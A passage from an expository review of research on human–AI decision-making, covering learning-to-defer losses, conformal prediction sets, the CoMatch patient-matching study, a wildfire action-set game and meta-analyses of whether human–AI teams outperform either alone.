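When the person is right, the model can defer without a penalty for failing to learn the answer. If a perfect pair exists within the chosen type of model, minimizing this loss finds it. The new loss is not convex, so training may miss that minimum, but it reached 97.9% on the same data. The older loss of Madras and colleagues reached 99.2% there but did poorly on several other datasets.

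Other researchers have extended the theory. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) analysed the benefit of training a model to complement a person and designed ways to learn from fewer human answers. Mao and colleagues point out that several losses for choosing among multiple experts share the weakness of the 2020 surrogate, in that they may miss a perfect solution within a limited type of model.

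### How the group's algorithm fared in later tests

Mozannar and colleagues also ran the group's algorithm on a wider set of tasks. It had the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 9 of 12 tests against six other methods. On hate-speech tweets, it reached 90.6%, compared with 92.6% for the best method, but on the noisiest set of everyday images it trailed the best method by about ten percentage points. On chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, it tied for first.

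They caution that the 2021 experiments used a different setting, with only one human answer per case instead of probabilities estimated from several annotators. This difference probably matters a great deal, because if the one recorded answer is right, the human loss is close to zero and the model can hardly beat it. Without a tight cap, the loop then trains the model on little more than the cases the person got wrong.

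In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) varied the share of cases handed to people and measured how much accuracy changed on those cases. The table shows their results for the group's algorithm. The last two galaxy figures are calculated from the effects they report.

| Data | Person alone | Model alone | Best mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
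| Synthetic | 77.2% | 66.6% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10H (everyday images) | 95.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Galaxy images | 74.3% | about 84% | about 82% |

The group's algorithm produced a team that beat both the person and the model only on the synthetic data. The other six methods all produced such teams on CIFAR-10H, so it was possible there too. On the galaxies, handing cases to people significantly lowered the algorithm's accuracy at every level, and the best of the seven methods showed no statistically significant gain. These results are not fully independent evidence, because Palomba and colleagues used the code from *Who Should Predict?* and also gave the algorithm single human answers.

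Simpler methods did surprisingly well in both comparisons. The train-first approach of Raghu and colleagues produced the best CIFAR-10H team, at 97.8%, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying it first. On the tweets, their best result came from a method that ignores the person's accuracy. Joint training seems to matter less for large networks already trained on other data than it did for the group's S-curves.

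Some newer work drops joint training because the language model is already trained. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns during use which of the model's answers to send to experts. The system receives feedback only on the answers it sends, and the penalty for sending one more depends on how busy the experts are, whereas b is a limit fixed in advance. People's accuracy may also depend on which cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods can send people mostly one class of case, and that people classify such lopsided sets less accurately.

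## 2022 to 2026: from dividing cases to guiding people, and tests with participants

The group's papers from 2019 to 2021 treat a person's accuracy on a case as fixed. In Okati and colleagues' formula, the person's prediction depends only on the features of that case. The formula doesn't account for how many cases the person has already decided, how hard they were, or whether the person knows that the model has passed this one on. Like De and colleagues in the regression paper, Okati and colleagues call for experiments in a real application.

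The team's advantage can depend on this assumption. In the hundred-case example, if seeing only unusual cases raised the person's error rate on them from 15% to 30%, the team would make 15 errors instead of 9, no fewer than the person alone.

Experiments suggest that people's accuracy does change. Pesenti and colleagues found that it can fall when the set of cases is lopsided, but it can also rise. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife images that a model had deferred. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction.

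### From choosing who decides to narrowing the options

The group had already begun to study tasks that unfold over time, such as semi-autonomous driving. In *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) designed a method that chooses whether a person or a machine has control at each step. Each action affects the situation the next agent will face, so the method optimises performance over the whole sequence. It learns two things separately: how each agent tends to act and how the environment responds. A car slows down in the same way whoever brakes, so observations of one driver also help to predict what would happen with another. In the model, however, a person's behaviour still depends only on the current state, so a driver who has just taken the wheel acts like one who has been driving for an hour.

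In 2022, the group turned to systems that help a person with each case. Such systems usually show the model's answer and leave the person to judge when to trust it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the single answer with a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers from which the person must choose.

They build the list by conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. The classifier gives each possible answer y a score f_y(x) between 0 and 1. For m calibration cases with known answers, the researchers calculate 1 minus the score of the right answer, sort the results from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff q. For a new case, the set is:

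C(x) = { y : 1 − f_y(x) ≤ q }

The set contains the right answer with a probability of about 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and α at 0.1, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a score of at least 0.2. For an image with scores of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog, 0.15 for fox and 0.05 for wolf, the person would have to choose between cat and dog.

A larger α produces shorter lists, which make the choice easier but omit the right answer more often. When the right answer is missing, the person is certain to be wrong. The system looks for the α at which people are most accurate. Triage is the special case in which each list contains either all the answers or only one, in which case the model has in effect decided. Unlike triage, the method does not limit the person's share of the work.

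To estimate people's accuracy for each α, Straitouri and colleagues assumed that removing some answers leaves a person's relative preferences among the others unchanged. Suppose a person chooses the right answer 60% of the time and three wrong ones 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. If the prediction set contains only the right answer and the most common wrong one, the person's accuracy rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. In simulations based on this assumption, the system cut experts' errors by about 80%. Some of the data came from real people, but none of them had chosen from a prediction set.

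In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran that test with 2,751 participants, who made 194,407 predictions about images. Participants had to choose from the set in a strict version, while in a lenient version the researchers encouraged them to do so but allowed other answers. Participants were more accurate with the strict version, which suggests that overriding the set lost them more correct answers than it gained.

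The same paper replaced the assumed preferences with a *bandit algorithm*, which tries different settings and increasingly uses those that work best. To speed up the search, the researchers assumed that a person who finds the right answer in a list would also find it in any shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, one response gives information about many values of α.

A cutoff selects answers by the classifier's scores alone, but a wrong answer on the list does harm only if the person might mistake it for the right one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) instead used a greedy algorithm to look for the sets that make people most accurate.

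Prediction sets can also cause new errors even when they raise average accuracy. If they raise a person's score from 80 to 90 right answers out of 100, they may have corrected 14 answers and caused 4 errors that the person would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, designed systems that keep such harm below a chosen frequency. Using predictions from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between avoiding harm and increasing accuracy. Their guarantee relies on an unverifiable assumption about how people would have answered under other conditions.

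### CoMatch: matching patients to appointments

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, returned to dividing decisions between a person and an algorithm. Their system, CoMatch, assigns patients to appointments. It cannot consider each patient separately, because a place that one patient takes is no longer available to the others. With n patients, it therefore chooses n − b matches together:

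maximise Σ f_r(x_i) over the matched pairs (i, r), with exactly n − b matches

Here f_r(x_i) is the algorithm's estimate of the probability that patient i would attend an appointment in time slot r. Each patient gets at most one appointment, and no slot can exceed its capacity. In this study, b is the number, rather than the share, of patients left to the person.

The researchers recruited 800 participants online, and each completed eight tasks, for a total of 6,400 tasks and 80,000 decisions. Every task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each. Participants saw only the 5 to 20 patients the algorithm had left for them, and had two minutes to place them. A coloured grid showed how likely each patient was to attend in each slot.

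By design, participants had better information than the algorithm. The grid showed the true probabilities of attendance, while the algorithm had only the averages for three types of patient. For one type, the average was 40% in the first slot and 50% in the second, so the algorithm rated the second higher. But in the first slot, most patients of this type were either very likely or very unlikely to attend. Some had about a 99% chance of attending in the first slot and 60% in the second, which only the participants could see.

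A computer with the participants' information could have solved every task optimally. The study therefore tests whether an algorithm with poor information but no such time pressure can help people who have good information but little time.

The researchers combined the participants' recorded matches with the algorithm's and used a bandit algorithm to search for the best b. The expected number of patients who attend rose as participants handled more of them, peaked when participants handled 18 of the 20, and then fell. At the peak, the team did better than participants alone, who did better than the algorithm alone. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues plot these differences but do not state their size.

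The best division depended on the participants' skill. The top 40% did best when they placed all 20 patients themselves, so this group showed no complementarity. The best b was 15 for the middle 20% and 18 for the bottom 40%, although in the bottom group no value was reliably better than the others.

The time limit probably explains much of the decline after 18. Participants with more patients to place left more of them without an appointment, and the researchers then assigned those patients at random. Among participants who finished every task, results were close to optimal even with all 20 patients. When the researchers left the remaining patients unassigned, the best b for the bottom group fell from 18 to 10. With more time, people might have gained little or nothing from the algorithm.

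The study measures how people perform as their share of the work changes, which the early papers assumed. But CoMatch optimises only how many decisions to hand over. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that a small task can still be hard if the probabilities are close together, and suggest choosing the decisions that suit people best.

### Why "never worse" needs no experiment

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues guarantee that, with the best b, the team does at least as well on average as the person or the algorithm alone. This follows from how they define the search. Let V(b) be the average result when the person places b patients. V(0) is then the algorithm's result and V(20) the person's. Both are among the options, so the best option cannot be worse than either:

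max V(b) ≥ max( V(0), V(20) )

The researchers describe this as achieving complementarity, but the two sides can be equal, as they were for the top 40% of participants. Complementarity requires some value between 0 and 20 to perform better than both 0 and 20, which can only be established by measurement.

The guarantee also applies to true averages, which researchers have to estimate. If they try 40 settings, the best measured result is probably partly due to chance. A setting that is best for a whole group may not suit every member. At b = 18, the best participants in the CoMatch study would do worse than they would alone.

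### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended prediction sets to sequences of decisions. Gomez Rodriguez lists it as accepted at the AISTATS conference in 2026. In the paper's game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the remaining burning tiles to their neighbours. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. For example, a healthy tile with five trees has a 50% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, so two burning neighbours give it a 75% chance. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles at the end.

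An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, rates every possible move. The system rescales the ratings q to run from 0 to 1 and gives the player an *action set*, which contains the agent's favourite move and every other move a for which:

q(a) + W ≥ q(favourite) − ε

ε determines how much freedom the player has. When it is 1, every burning tile is available and the player is effectively unaided. When it is 0, only the favourite and moves with almost the same rating remain. W, a small random boost, limits how much a slight change in ε can affect the average result. A search algorithm can therefore test a few values, discard ranges that do clearly worse, and examine the rest more closely.

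The researchers recruited 1,600 participants, who played 16,000 games with about 40 values of ε. At the best setting, the average reward was 29.65% higher than for unaided players and 2.31% higher than for the agent alone. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01).

Players lose a point for each tile that catches fire, so the percentages are reductions in the number of tiles lost. If unaided players lost 100 tiles over several games, the agent would lose about 72 and the supported players about 70. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore comes from the agent. The forest has only 100 tiles, so the players themselves save at most about two more per game.

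Even so, this result is in one way more impressive than CoMatch's, because the agent was much better than the players and the researchers gave the players no extra information to make up for it. The best results came with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, when players could choose only among moves that the agent rated almost equally. The players seem to have corrected some of the agent's small mistakes, and a better agent might make fewer of them.

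The researchers appear to have chosen the best setting and measured its advantage on the same games, which may exaggerate the gain. But several values of ε produced teams that beat both the players and the agent. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent real decisions. They also suggest varying ε with the state of the game, since players may need more freedom in some situations than in others.

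### When the person makes every decision

Other work by the group leaves every decision to the person. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) distinguish this setting from triage in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026. A person forms a view about a yes-or-no question, sees how confident the AI is that the answer is yes, and then decides. The researchers study how quickly someone could learn the best way to combine their own confidence with the AI's.

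The person's confidence and the AI's are perfectly *aligned* if a "yes" never becomes less likely to be correct when either rises. The best rule is then to decide "yes" whenever the AI's confidence reaches a threshold, which is set separately for each level of human confidence. With 4 levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, a learner has to find 4 thresholds instead of the best decision for each of 52 combinations.

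Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure this advantage by *regret*, the total benefit lost while learning. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H·B·T). With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(H·T·log T), regardless of how many confidence levels the AI uses.

They tested this on data from two earlier studies, in which people predicted the outcome of a card game or answered questions about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. Alignment was imperfect, but algorithms that relied on it still learned faster than one that did not, except on the income question. The learners were algorithms working through recorded decisions, so the experiments do not show that people would learn faster. They also do not test whether the person and the AI together outperform each alone.

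### The claim that teams do better

The CoMatch and wildfire studies support Gomez-Rodriguez's claim in the CORDIS article that human–AI teams outperform both people and algorithms, though each tested one artificial task with participants recruited online. Evidence from other researchers suggests that such gains are far from guaranteed.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The wildfire game is an exception to this pattern. Most of the experiments let people decide freely how to use the AI's output, which the group's strict prediction sets are meant to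 avoid. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence against ordinary AI advice than against triage or action sets.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared automation with assistance in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which included an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. The results support the original idea of dividing cases, but also show that human effort depends on how the system presents a case.

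As models improve, it will become easier for a team to outperform the person alone but harder to outperform the model alone. In the hundred-case example, if the model's error rate on unusual cases fell from 40% to 15%, the same as the person's, full automation would produce 9 errors, as few as the best team, and the person would add nothing. The wildfire players' small advantage over the agent could disappear in this way. An advantage based on information the model lacks, as in CoMatch, could last longer if people have enough time to use that information and nobody finds a way to give it to the model.
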